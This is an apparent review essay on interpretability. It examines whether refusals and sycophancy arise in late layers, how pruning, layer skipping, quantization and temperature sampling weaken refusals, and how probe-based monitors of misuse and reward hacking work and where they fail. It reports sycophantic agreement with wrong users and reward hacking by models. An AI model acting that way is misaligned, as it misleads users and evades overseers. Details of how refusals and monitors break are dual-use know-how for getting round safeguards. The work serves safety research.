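The controls make these results look stronger than they are. The researchers chose only control pairs that the model correctly answered "yes", so none of the 30 pairs per model could have switched from "yes" to "no". A fairer control would use questions whose correct answer is "no" and check how often "yes" is ahead at some layer before the last.

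Switching off the heads raises a similar problem. If it simply made the model say "yes" more often, it would correct the failures and leave the control answers intact. In Gemma, where "yes" led most often, switching them off corrected few failures.

A comparison with base models gives better evidence of a late effect. Deng and colleagues measured how much more each model favoured "yes" for the comparison person than for the person from the stereotyped group. In the failures, this gap was much larger in the instruction-tuned models than in their base versions. It peaked at layer 24 of 32 in Llama, 31 of 32 in Mistral and 61 of 62 in Gemma. Because the gap compares "yes" with "no", it can't distinguish suppression from competition.

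The added sentence also makes these prompts resemble the forbidden-word experiments, because the warning is in the prompt. Without that sentence, none of the three models made this error significantly more often than the opposite one, in which a model accepts the evidence only when it concerns the stereotyped group.

### Agreeing with someone who is wrong

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a person at the expense of the facts. Researchers can use it to test directly whether a correct answer can lead in the middle layers and lose in later ones, by asking a multiple-choice question and telling the model that someone favours a particular wrong option.

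| Study | Who suggests the wrong answer | Model | Where the wrong answer takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The user, before the question | Llama-3.1-8B | About layer 19 of 32 |
| Joswin and colleagues | A physician, after the question | Llama-3.1-8B | Layer 17 of 32 |
| Joswin and colleagues | A physician, after the question | Gemma-2-9B | Layer 28 of 42 |
| Joswin and colleagues | A physician, after the question | Qwen3-8B | Layer 29 of 36 |
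| Kumarappan and Mujoo | Three other models | Llama-3.1-8B | Layers 14 to 18 of 32 |

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, found that seven models agreed with a user's wrong opinion 64% of the time on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, neither answer had a clear lead in the first ten layers. The correct answer then gained strength when the user gave no opinion, but never gained a strong lead when the user gave one. Despite the study's title, the opinion seems to have kept the correct answer from forming rather than overriding it. This looks more like early diversion than late suppression, although it happens in the middle of the network.

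When the suggestion comes after the question, the model can work out the answer first. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) used medical exam questions followed by a hint from a person with a stated level of training. A wrong hint from a board-certified physician lowered Llama's accuracy to 15%, while the same hint from a first-year student lowered it much less.

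Joswin and colleagues trained probes to identify the correct option from activations on questions without a hint, then applied them to questions with one. On questions where the physician's hint changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from over 90% to about 5% after layer 28. Random guessing would score 25%, so the probes were systematically detecting some other option, presumably the one in the hint. The researchers conclude that the hint erases the correct answer.

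"Erases" is too strong, because the probes examine only one position. The model can't attend to later tokens, so a hint that follows the question can't change the activations at the question's tokens. In one example, Gemma wrote out the correct medical reasoning after a hint and then chose an option that contradicted it. The knowledge was still available, even if the final position no longer held the correct option.

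Causal evidence also points to the middle of the network. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct arguments from three other models for a wrong answer, which made it abandon a correct answer on 76% of questions. They then replaced its residual stream with one from a run without the arguments. Doing this at layer 12 or earlier had no effect, because later layers brought the wrong answer back. Doing it at layer 18 or later restored about 97% of the probability that the correct answer had lost.

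The last 14 layers therefore could not reintroduce the wrong answer by themselves. In Rana's equivalent test with forbidden words, by contrast, the last two layers were enough to restore most of the suppression. Kumarappan and Mujoo also found that base models gave in at least as often as instruction-tuned ones in 10 of 12 comparisons, so the weakness doesn't come mainly from the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

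Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that models detect the user's error and agree regardless. In twelve models, many of the same attention heads responded to both false statements and users' false beliefs. Switching off these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but barely changed the model's accuracy on factual statements. As with refusals, though, a model can register that Sydney is not the capital of Australia without "Canberra" becoming its most likely answer at any layer.

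Pandey also looked for a late override by using the logit lens to compare prompts on which the model corrected the user with prompts on which it agreed. The difference between them peaked before the last layer in Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B and then shrank by about half, but in Llama-3.1-70B it was largest at the last layer. Pandey interprets the earlier peaks as evidence that late layers in smaller models override a correct answer. But if the correct answer led on both kinds of prompt until a late override, the two kinds should look similar in the middle layers and differ most at the end. The earlier peaks suggest that the two kinds of prompt had already separated before the late layers.

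### When a model fails to recognize what is sensitive

A safeguard can also fail because nothing triggers it. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared base and aligned versions of Llama 3 on two kinds of question about racial stereotypes. Explicit questions asked whether the model agreed with a stereotype, while implicit ones asked it to match the words "black" and "white" with pairs such as "revolver" and "wallet".

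In the 70-billion-parameter model, alignment reduced agreement with explicit stereotypes from 50% to 8%. But on the implicit questions, the share of answers that linked "black" with the negative item rose from 64% to 91%. An unbiased model would score about 50%. When the questions used names associated with Black and white people instead, the aligned model scored 39%.

To see how the 8-billion-parameter models interpreted the two words, the researchers took the words' activations from the implicit questions and inserted them into a prompt asking whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. Activations from the aligned model favoured "color", while those from the base model did not strongly favour either answer. Names still led the aligned model to answer "race", so it had not lost the concept of race.

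Sun and colleagues then replaced the activations of "black" and "white" with activations from the phrase "Race: black and white". This reduced biased answers from 97% to 71% on average, and worked best in early layers, such as layers 5 to 14 of 32. In the race model of stopping, this resembles a trigger failure. The aligned model can avoid a stereotype once it represents race, but it often fails to represent race when the question is ambiguous.

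Intervening on the early layers may have worked best partly because a change there can affect more of the later layers. The score for "race" and "color" was an average over all layers, so the intervention is the main evidence that the problem starts early. If the aligned model reads "black" as a colour, some of its answers may reflect the colour's associations with guilt and danger rather than bias about people. When the prompt stated that the words were colours, the 70-billion-parameter model gave almost the same share of biased answers, 94%.

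### When declining is the default

When someone asks about a person or thing, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to do the opposite of late suppression. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how interpretable features inside this model influence one another. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* summarizes their finding as features that respond to known names suppressing a default tendency to decline.

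When someone asks a model which sport a famous athlete plays, its tendency to say "I don't know" is active by default, but recognizing the name inhibits it, so the model answers. If the name is invented, nothing inhibits this tendency and the model declines to answer. If the name is familiar but the model lacks the relevant fact, recognition may still inhibit the tendency, and the model may make something up. This may explain some hallucinations, which are confident statements with no basis in fact.

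Researchers found similar features in Gemma 2 2B. Changing these features could make the model decline questions about familiar names or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. The features came from the base model but also affected the chat model, so chat training may have repurposed an existing ability to recognize names.

In the race model's terms, declining is the go process here and recognition is the stop process. There may be no hidden answer behind an "I don't know" about an invented name, so late suppression may not explain every such response. The default of declining can also return when the model knows the answer. In later work published in Transformer Circuits Thread, asking a model to play a child strengthened its "I don't know" feature on a question it could normally answer.

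The method has important limits. Lindsey and colleagues study a simplified replacement for the model, although they test their conclusions by intervening on the original, and they report satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Inhibition between features also doesn't show that "I don't know" would rank first at an intermediate layer. Declining for lack of knowledge differs from refusing a burglary request, which the model may be able to answer.

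### Why one mechanism is unlikely

Of these behaviours, only the denial of evidence about stereotyped groups resembles late suppression, and competition without an inhibitor explains it about as well. The wrong-dip is a correction, but it is usually complete by the middle of the network. Sycophancy also depends mainly on the middle layers, at least in Llama-3.1-8B. The implicit bias in Llama 3 is consistent with a failure to recognize what is sensitive, and Claude's default is consistent with a mechanism that suppresses declining rather than answering.

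Late changes of answer are also too common to show that a safety mechanism is at work. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) found that when text contradicted an image, models that process both often had the right answer in intermediate layers and then switched to the wrong one. But their predictions also changed at similar depths when the text and image agreed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that neighbouring layers systematically counteract each other in five of seven major open models.

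Differences within a single model are especially hard to explain with one mechanism. In Llama-3.1-8B, pressure from other models has had its full effect by layer 18, while the gap on stereotype questions peaks at layer 24. Base models already give in to this pressure, but the large gap on stereotype questions appears only after instruction tuning.

Some components may still serve several behaviours. The heads Pandey identified responded both to false statements and to users' mistakes. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) classes sycophancy and failures to refuse as problems of behavioural control, and hallucination as a problem of representation. But neither finding implies that these behaviours share a way of stopping a response. A model could use the same heads to detect false statements in several tasks and still determine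 its response to each one in different layers.

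## How pruning, layer skipping and sampling weaken refusals

People who run language models often remove layers, skip some layers for some tokens, store numbers less precisely, or sample tokens more randomly, to save money or get more varied text. These routine changes show how fragile refusals are, though weakening refusals isn't their purpose. If late layers hold back an answer that has already formed, damaging those layers should release it. Similarly, when Deng damaged late layers, the answers that changed were mostly ones the intact model had corrected along the way.

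However, a model may stop refusing because of general damage that also stops it from doing arithmetic. If it doesn't lose refusal faster than its other abilities, or doesn't then write fluent harmful answers, general damage explains the result just as well as a specific weakness in refusal. Even if it does both, that wouldn't establish late suppression, because the change might have kept the model from recognizing harm, or weakened a refusal that had scored higher than the harmful answer without suppressing it.

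### Skipping layers to save computation

Some models run different layers for different tokens. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) tested two such versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. FlexiDepth can skip whole layers from layer 17 onwards, while DiffSkip skips only the feed-forward parts. For comparison, the paper tested ShortGPT and LaCo, which permanently reduce the model to 24 layers. Another language model judged whether the responses were harmful.

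| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Harmful responses on WildJailbreak | Maths score | General knowledge score | Responses stuck in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 8.33% | 70% | 67% | 0% |
| FlexiDepth | 41.67% | 66% | 66% | 4% |
| DiffSkip | 31.25% | 63% | 63% | 92% |
| ShortGPT | 60.42% | 2% | 30% | 98% |
| LaCo | 41.67% | 3% | 34% | 89% |

FlexiDepth gave five times as many harmful responses as the full model but lost little ability in maths and general knowledge and rarely got stuck, which is good evidence of a weakness specific to safety. The damage to ShortGPT looks more general. It could barely do maths, and it also refused 77% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which tests whether models refuse requests that only sound dangerous. DiffSkip did well on short answers but usually got stuck in long ones, so its harmful responses are harder to interpret.

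FlexiDepth still refused most direct requests. Its rate of harmful responses rose from 0.3% to 1.6% on StrongREJECT, a set of plainly harmful requests. The rate rose much more, from 9% to 55%, on prompts that people had written to get around safety training. Skipping layers may therefore weaken refusals mainly when the model was already close to complying.

In another model, direct requests were affected too. When a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct skipped some of its feed-forward parts, harmful responses on HarmBench rose from 4% to 42%. Its maths score rose slightly, but its score on a coding test fell from 74% to 56%. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of skipping from the effect of the training that taught the model to skip.

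### Skipping matters most while the model reads the prompt

Li and Harris then made FlexiDepth run all its layers during prompt processing, during generation, or during both.

| When all layers ran | Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | Harmful responses, HarmBench | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither phase | 41.67% | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Prompt processing | 9.6% | 5.0% | 27.6% |
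| Generation | 36.4% | 13.2% | 4.8% |
| Both phases | 7.6% | 5.0% | 7.2% |

Restoring the layers during prompt processing prevented most of the extra harmful responses, while restoring them during generation helped much less. Part of the improvement came from a general increase in refusals, since the model also refused more than twice as many harmless prompts. When all layers ran in both phases, the model rarely gave harmful responses or refused harmless prompts, so skipping layers caused most of these errors.

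We would expect these results if prompt processing determines whether the model refuses. But they don't rule out late-layer suppression of the first word, because the model also computes that word in this phase. They are evidence against the idea that layers 17 to 32 must keep suppressing the harmful answer at every later token.

In a test that restored one layer at a time, FlexiDepth gave harmful responses 50.0% of the time with no layers restored. Restoring either layer 18 or layer 20 during prompt processing lowered this to 21.9%. Restoring layer 23 lowered it only to 46.9%, and restoring layer 32, the last one, left it at 50.0%. Layer 18 made no difference when restored only during generation.

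Layers 18 and 20 are only a little past the middle of the network, so a suppressor confined to the last layers would have produced the opposite pattern. The evidence is limited, though. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 32 prompts, in which case restoring layer 23 changed the outcome for one of them. Restoring a layer also has no effect if FlexiDepth was already running it, so the result for layer 32 is informative only if the model often skipped that layer.

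### Recognizing harm and answering anyway

Li and Harris tested whether skipping layers weakened refusals by making harmful requests harder to recognize. They trained a linear probe at each layer to detect harmful requests from the last token of the prompt, and the probe at layer 16 scored 0.946 out of 1. FlexiDepth always runs the first 16 layers, so skipping can't have removed this information.

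For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the probe classified the layer 20 activations as harmful, but the model still gave a harmful answer. In these cases, the information needed to recognize the harm was present but didn't lead to a refusal.

The researchers also changed individual decisions about whether to run or skip a later layer while the model processed the prompt. In six combinations of prompt and layer, skipping the layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer. In another, running a layer that had been skipped turned a harmful answer into a refusal. Another 170 refusals did not change. If those tests also involved skipping a layer, about 3% of the skips turned a refusal into a harmful answer.

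In one of the six, the prompt asked for a fake news report about a government disaster. The model refused when it ran layer 21, but began "Here is a fake news report" when it skipped that layer. The answer is fluent, and skipping one layer is unlikely to have caused much general damage to the model.

These results are evidence of a gap between recognizing harm and refusing, but not of simple suppression by the last layers. The layers that mattered most were near the middle, and removing any one of the tested layers left most refusals intact. Li and Harris also didn't check whether the opening of the fake report had ranked first before the model refused. Skipping layer 21 changes the input to every later layer, so the model may have formed the harmful answer only because the layer was skipped.

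A transfer experiment suggests that the push towards refusal already exists by layer 16. The researchers took the activations at the last prompt token from a request to exploit security flaws and inserted them into a request to find and repair such flaws. The response began with a claim that the model was "not capable of providing tutorials", but went on to explain how to repair the flaws. A random change of the same size didn't have this effect. This was only one example, but it suggests that a signal from the middle layers can trigger the words of a refusal while leaving the model's interpretation of the task largely intact.

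Which layers are skipped matters more than how many. Li and Harris trained their own system, SafeDepth, to account for safety when choosing which layers to skip. On WildJailbreak, it gave harmful responses 30% of the time, compared with FlexiDepth's 42%, while using about a quarter less computation per response. The full model gave harmful responses 8% of the time.

### Removing layers permanently

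Depth pruning removes whole layers, usually those that change the residual stream least. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) pruned four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts before pruning and 29% to 51% afterwards.

The apparent loss of safety was large, but other abilities suffered more. The models kept at most 7% of their original score in maths and at most 5% in function calling, which means writing correctly formatted commands for other software. After Llama-3.2-1B lost two of its 16 layers, a program could read only 6% of its attempted function calls. The researchers counted refusals by looking for typical phrases near the start of each response and didn't judge whether answers to unsafe prompts were harmful, so garbled text would count as a failure to refuse. General damage therefore explains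 these results at least as well as a specific weakness in refusals.

Developers usually retrain a model briefly after pruning it. When Dhoka and colleagues retrained pruned models on one million tokens split evenly among six kinds of example, including refusals, the models recovered 96–104% of their original safety score. That score averages the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless ones answered. Maths performance recovered to only 15–38% of its original level.

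Retraining after pruning restored refusal much more easily than maths, but this may be because the models relearned refusal from examples in the retraining data. Qwen2.5-1.5B, when retrained without refusal examples, refused only 50% of unsafe prompts, compared with 97% before pruning. Its safety score barely changed because it also refused fewer harmless prompts, 6% instead of 51%.

Other methods, called dynamic pruning, remove different parts of the model for each prompt. Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, tested this on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They removed 30% of the channels (the dimensions of a layer's internal activity) in the parts of the network they pruned. When a prompt looked harmful, their method protected the channels most active on harmful prompts. This raised the refusal rate by 13% to 50% compared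 with ordinary dynamic pruning.

Refusals therefore depend partly on which channels survive. Patel and colleagues left the last three layers untouched in all their experiments, so refusals can weaken without direct damage to those layers. The study didn't test maths or similar abilities. The researchers warn that low toxicity scores after heavy pruning may reflect flat, incoherent writing instead of safer answers.

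*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) separates these outcomes by sorting responses into coherent refusals, incoherent text and coherent harmful answers. In a model that processes both images and text, safety deteriorated sharply when pruning removed between 30% and 50% of the weights. At 50%, the researchers also removed 30 components that had seemed critical to safety. The model gave coherent refusals 32.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% when they removed random components, so the 30 components were not essential to refusal in the pruned model.

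### Storing numbers less precisely

Quantization compresses a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits, which adds small errors throughout the network. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), earlier work found that compression can strengthen refusals as well as weaken them.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine versions, refusals fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while text quality improved or stayed within 2 points of the original. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two common methods for storing weights with 4 bits. A different 4-bit format changed refusal rates by less than 3 points, so the method mattered as well as the number of bits. In other versions, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B with AWQ or GPTQ, quality and refusals both fell sharply.

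The nine versions seem to lose refusal faster than general ability, although the quality measures are crude. On one measure, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 8 points higher after quantization, even though its refusals fell by 68 points. Kadadekar measured quality separately from refusal, so the scores don't show whether the new answers to harmful requests were fluent or useful.

The refusal direction barely changed in the quantized versions that Kadadekar examined. Its cosine similarity to the original stayed above 0.97 in all of them, including some that had lost most of their refusals. This is consistent with a gap between an internal signal and the model's behaviour. But a model can activate the same direction less strongly, and cosine similarity doesn't measure the strength of activation.

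Developers can also quantize the key-value cache, where a model stores the information about earlier tokens that attention uses. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) tested this in eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They counted how many of each model's original refusals turned into compliance, and measured general damage with perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

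The models failed in different ways. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%, which suggests that refusal was specifically vulnerable. Qwen2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals at 4 bits, but this is weak evidence about refusal in particular because its perplexity was already about 1,800 times the original with a 6-bit cache. Llama-3.1-8B lost only 1.7% of its refusals with a 3-bit cache even though its perplexity rose to 31, so refusal is not always the first ability to fail.

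Larger models could also lose their refusals. Mistral-Small, with 24 billion parameters, kept its refusals with a 4-bit cache, but Qwen2.5-72B lost 98.4% of its refusals with a 2-bit cache. At 2 bits, models can lose the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The 9-billion-parameter Yi-1.5 complied with 55% of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused, while its refusal rate on safe prompts rose from 2% to 85%.

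Xu and colleagues also cut the cache to 3 bits in one layer at a time to find the layer where this reduced refusals the most.

| Model | Most sensitive layer | Total layers | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 28 | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 32 | 34.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1 | 42 | 5.4% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 31 | 48 | 23.5% |

None of these layers is near the end of the network. Errors in an early layer affect everything after it, so the test doesn't show that those layers determine whether the model refuses. A better test protects the early layers and damages the rest. When the researchers kept the first two layers of Qwen2.5-7B at full precision and the other 26 at 4-bit precision, the loss of refusals fell from 90.3% to 1.9%.

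This model therefore kept refusing even when the caches in all the late layers were imprecise. That is evidence against a fragile suppressor that depends on late attention to the prompt. It is weaker evidence about the feed-forward parts, because quantizing the cache doesn't directly change them. Those parts accounted for most of the difference Rana found in the last layer.

### Sampling at a higher temperature

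Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. The software divides every logit by the temperature T before applying the softmax, so the probability of token i becomes

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose a reply can begin only with "I", which leads to a refusal, or "Sure", which leads to a harmful answer. If the logit of "I" is 4 higher than that of "Sure", the model refuses with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−4 / T)), which is 98% at temperature 1 and 88% at temperature 2. At temperature 2, the model would refuse 98% of the time if the difference were 8, but only 62% if it were 1.

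Temperature takes effect after the last layer, so it doesn't change how the model computes the first token's logits. Varying it can show how large the final margin is, but not how the layers produced it. A margin of 4 gives the same 88% whether the model never formed the harmful answer or suppressed it in its last layers.

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard and colleagues measured how sampling affects refusals in seven models. They took the prompts that each model refused when it always chose the most probable token, then sampled ten new responses to each. At temperature 2, the models still refused 91.9% of the time on average, with a range of 84% to 98% across models and sets of prompts. For 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, at least one of the ten responses was coherent and not a refusal.

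The table shows what happened to harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had originally refused.

| Response | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a standard opening | 72.5% | 47.3% |
| Refusal in other words | 23.1% | 45.2% |
| Coherent and not a refusal | 4.3% | 6.2% |
| Garbled or unclear | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The higher temperature changed the wording of refusals much more than it changed whether the model refused. A model that doesn't use its usual opening can still refuse in other words, so real refusals are more robust than the two-word example suggests.

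The failures were also concentrated in certain prompts. If every prompt had the same 6.2% chance of failing, about 47% of prompts would fail at least once in ten attempts. For this model, 25% did. We would expect this if the margin in favour of refusing is small for some prompts and large for others.

These results pass the first test for a specific weakness, since the models lost some refusals while most of their text stayed coherent. That coherence depended on sampling settings that exclude unlikely tokens. In a trial at temperature 2, Llama-3.1-8B produced garbled text 99.97% of the time with its default settings, so Howard and colleagues used a stricter method for that model. Without this change, general damage would have made the model appear to lose nearly all its refusals.

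The second test is harder to pass, because a coherent response that isn't a refusal may still be harmless. It might discuss the topic safely, or the prompt itself might have been harmless, as some were. Howard and colleagues report on 310 new responses, generated at temperature 2, to 31 prompts where the original response had offered help before refusing. Of these new responses, 104 were coherent and not refusals, but only 31 were harmful.

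The largest model, Qwen3.8-27B, had the lowest survival rate on any set of prompts, 84% on WildJailbreak. Its sampling settings allowed more unlikely tokens than those of the smaller Qwen models, so this result doesn't show that larger models are more fragile. Some of its lost refusals may also have become garbled text, which made up about 7% of its responses to one group of those prompts.

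## What suppressed responses mean for monitoring

If safety behaviour works by suppressing responses in the late layers, a monitor that reads the intermediate layers could detect a harmful answer that doesn't appear in the output. The output would then be poor evidence of how close the model came to giving that answer.

Suppose two 32-layer models answer the burglary request with "I cannot", and in both the final logit of "I" is 4 higher than that of "Sure". In the first model, "I" has led since layer 10. In the second, "Sure" led by 5 at layer 28, and the last four layers reversed the order. The replies and the final probabilities are the same, but damage to the last four layers might make only the second model comply. A developer who looks only at the output can't tell which model is more fragile.

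A monitor can detect that the model has recognized a harmful request even if no harmful answer forms. The monitors that AI companies now run mostly perform this simpler task.

### How a probe-based monitor works

The simplest monitor of this kind uses a linear probe. In the baseline method that Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe, a developer collects labelled examples and trains a logistic regression on one layer's activations. For an activation vector h, the probe calculates

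p = σ(w · h + b)

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The monitor raises an alarm when p exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harm but causes more false alarms.

Probes take little compute because the model has already computed the activations h. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even Gemma 3 4B as a separate monitor would take about 8 billion per token.

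Scoring text while the model is still writing it makes the probe harder to train, because the labels usually apply to whole conversations. Two conversations may begin with the same harmless sentences, and only one may turn harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe's score for the shared beginning towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues gave most weight to the tokens where the probe's harm score was highest, so the probe could score the beginning as harmless without much penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token would not trigger an alarm. Probes that read all the layers worked better than probes that read fewer, which suggests evidence of harm is spread over many layers.

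### What current monitors detect

Cunningham and colleagues tested their system on real traffic to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a second classifier, a fine-tuned language model. After combining the two scores, the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, or fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges that the probe passed on. People trying to extract help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

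In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. One remedy was to use the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average, because a short harmful passage barely changes the average of a long text. They also let the probe decide clear cases and sent uncertain ones to a language model. This combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone and used the language model less than 10% of the time. The work informed the monitors Google now runs on Gemini, but it did little to stop attackers who adapt their prompts to get past a monitor. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic has also deployed a system that begins with a probe.

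Companies use probes to watch for misconduct by models as well as users. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that read a model's activations at every token it generates and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators that use more computation. OpenAI said this takes roughly 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes probes followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

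In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) give more detail about which parts of a conversation trigger an alarm. They trained a small network to read one layer of Beam, a model from Reflection AI, and to carry information forward from earlier tokens. Their data came from long sessions in which AI agents used tools. A language model divided each session into chunks, such as a single request or action, and labelled over a million of them.

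With a threshold chosen to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the monitor caught 93.1% of harmful chunks. A language model reading the text caught 72.7%, but it flagged fewer harmless chunks (7.2%, compared with 10.8%). When the limit on harmless sessions was tightened to 1%, the monitor caught 65.0% of harmful chunks and the language model caught 27.7%.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks that had beaten Beam's own safeguards. If flagged attacks count as blocked, the monitor cut the attackers' success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the attackers had no chance to adapt to it. Most alarms came before the answer began, so the monitor usually didn't need any part of a harmful answer to flag an attack, and its success isn't evidence that one had formed.

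### Why a harmful concept is ambiguous

A model has to represent burglary to refuse a request about it, so a probe that detects burglary can flag the request whether the model refuses or complies. FlexiDepth, for instance, answered many prompts that a probe had identified as harmful.

A probe's alarm is evidence of compliance only if it is more common when the model complies than when it refuses. Suppose a probe fires on 95% of the harmful requests that a model answers and on 95% of those it refuses. For a harmful request, an alarm then does not change the odds of compliance. The same probe could still be excellent at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

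The concept may also be active when nobody intends harm, such as when a locksmith asks how burglars open a certain lock. Kramár and colleagues chose to study cyberattacks partly because harmful requests in that field closely resemble valuable defensive ones.

Alfano and colleagues tested how well a monitor can separate harmful help from the conversation around it. They trained one version on a label for each chunk of a session and another on one label for the whole session. At picking out harmful help from the model, the first scored 0.86 and the second 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. But the second was slightly better at detecting sessions that contained harm somewhere (0.96 vs. 0.95). A monitor can therefore be very good at detecting that a conversation involves harm but poor at finding where the model helped.

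Even their main monitor, which was trained on labels for individual chunks, flagged 21.0% of the harmless chunks in harmful sessions, compared with 0.8% of chunks in wholly harmless sessions. An earlier harmful request may keep the monitor's score high while the model refuses or does something unrelated. However, many of the flagged chunks looked harmful when the researchers read them, so some of these apparent false positives were probably labelling errors.

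### False alarms when harm is rare

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if few requests are harmful. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor detects 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The probability that a flagged request is harmful, called the monitor's precision, is

(0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.087

Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless requests, so only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

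Detecting every harmful request would barely change this figure, but cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would raise precision to about 49%. A second check that confirms 90% of the correct alarms and dismisses 98% of the false ones would leave about 86 correct and 20 false alarms, raising precision to 81%. This works only if the second check doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less with a language model's scores than two language models' scores agreed with each other, so the probe is useful to combine with a language model.

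The monitor's precision is much lower for finding harmful answers than for finding harmful requests. If the model refuses 95 of the 100 harmful requests, and the monitor detects refused and answered requests equally well, only about 5 of the 1,094 alarms involve a harmful answer.

A monitor has more chances to raise a false alarm in a longer session. If each chunk had a 0.8% chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, a harmless session of 100 chunks would have a 55% chance of triggering at least one. Real errors tend to cluster, and the rate depends heavily on the kind of work. Alfano and colleagues' monitor flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the longest of which had about a million tokens.

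### Measuring how close the model came

A monitor has to compare possible responses to measure how close a refusing model came to complying. It can use the margin between a compliant opening and a refusing one, such as the logit of "Sure" minus the logit of "I". Both models in the earlier example have a final margin of −4, but at layer 28 the margin is negative in the first model and +5 in the second. Tracking the margin through the layers would therefore tell them apart.

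A positive margin, like any lead in an intermediate layer, needs to be compared with the margin for a similar harmless request, such as the one about changing a lock. The monitor would also need to measure the margin where the answer begins if a reasoning model starts nearly every response with "Okay".

Another option is to combine a probe for harm with a probe for refusal. Linear probes can predict refusal almost perfectly at the end of the prompt, at least on the requests that Howard and colleagues used.

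| | Refusal likely | Refusal unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm detected** | The model will probably decline | The model may be about to help, so this case should get the first review |
| **No harm detected** | The model may be about to refuse a harmless request | The answer is probably ordinary, unless the probe has missed the harm |

This would make a harm signal much less ambiguous, but it wouldn't show whether a harmful answer had formed before a refusal. Attacks could also disrupt either probe.

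A developer can also estimate the risk without looking inside the model, by sampling many replies to the same request. If the model has a 2% chance of complying, ten samples have only an 18% chance of including a reply that complies, and about 150 are needed to raise that chance to 95%. Sampling reflects only the final probabilities, so it can't detect a harmful answer that was the most likely one at layer 28 but had become very unlikely by the final layer.

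A newer readout, the Jacobian lens, may help with the layers where the logit lens fails. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replace all the layers after layer l with one matrix:

Jₗ = E[∂h_final / ∂hₗ]

The matrix Jₗ gives the average effect, over 1,000 prompts, of a small change at layer l on the final residual stream at the same and later token positions. Applying the usual unembedding step to Jₗhₗ shows which words the activity hₗ tends to make the model say, immediately or later. The logit lens is the special case in which Jₗ is the identity matrix. In roughly the first third of the model, the Jacobian lens still gave mostly meaningless words.

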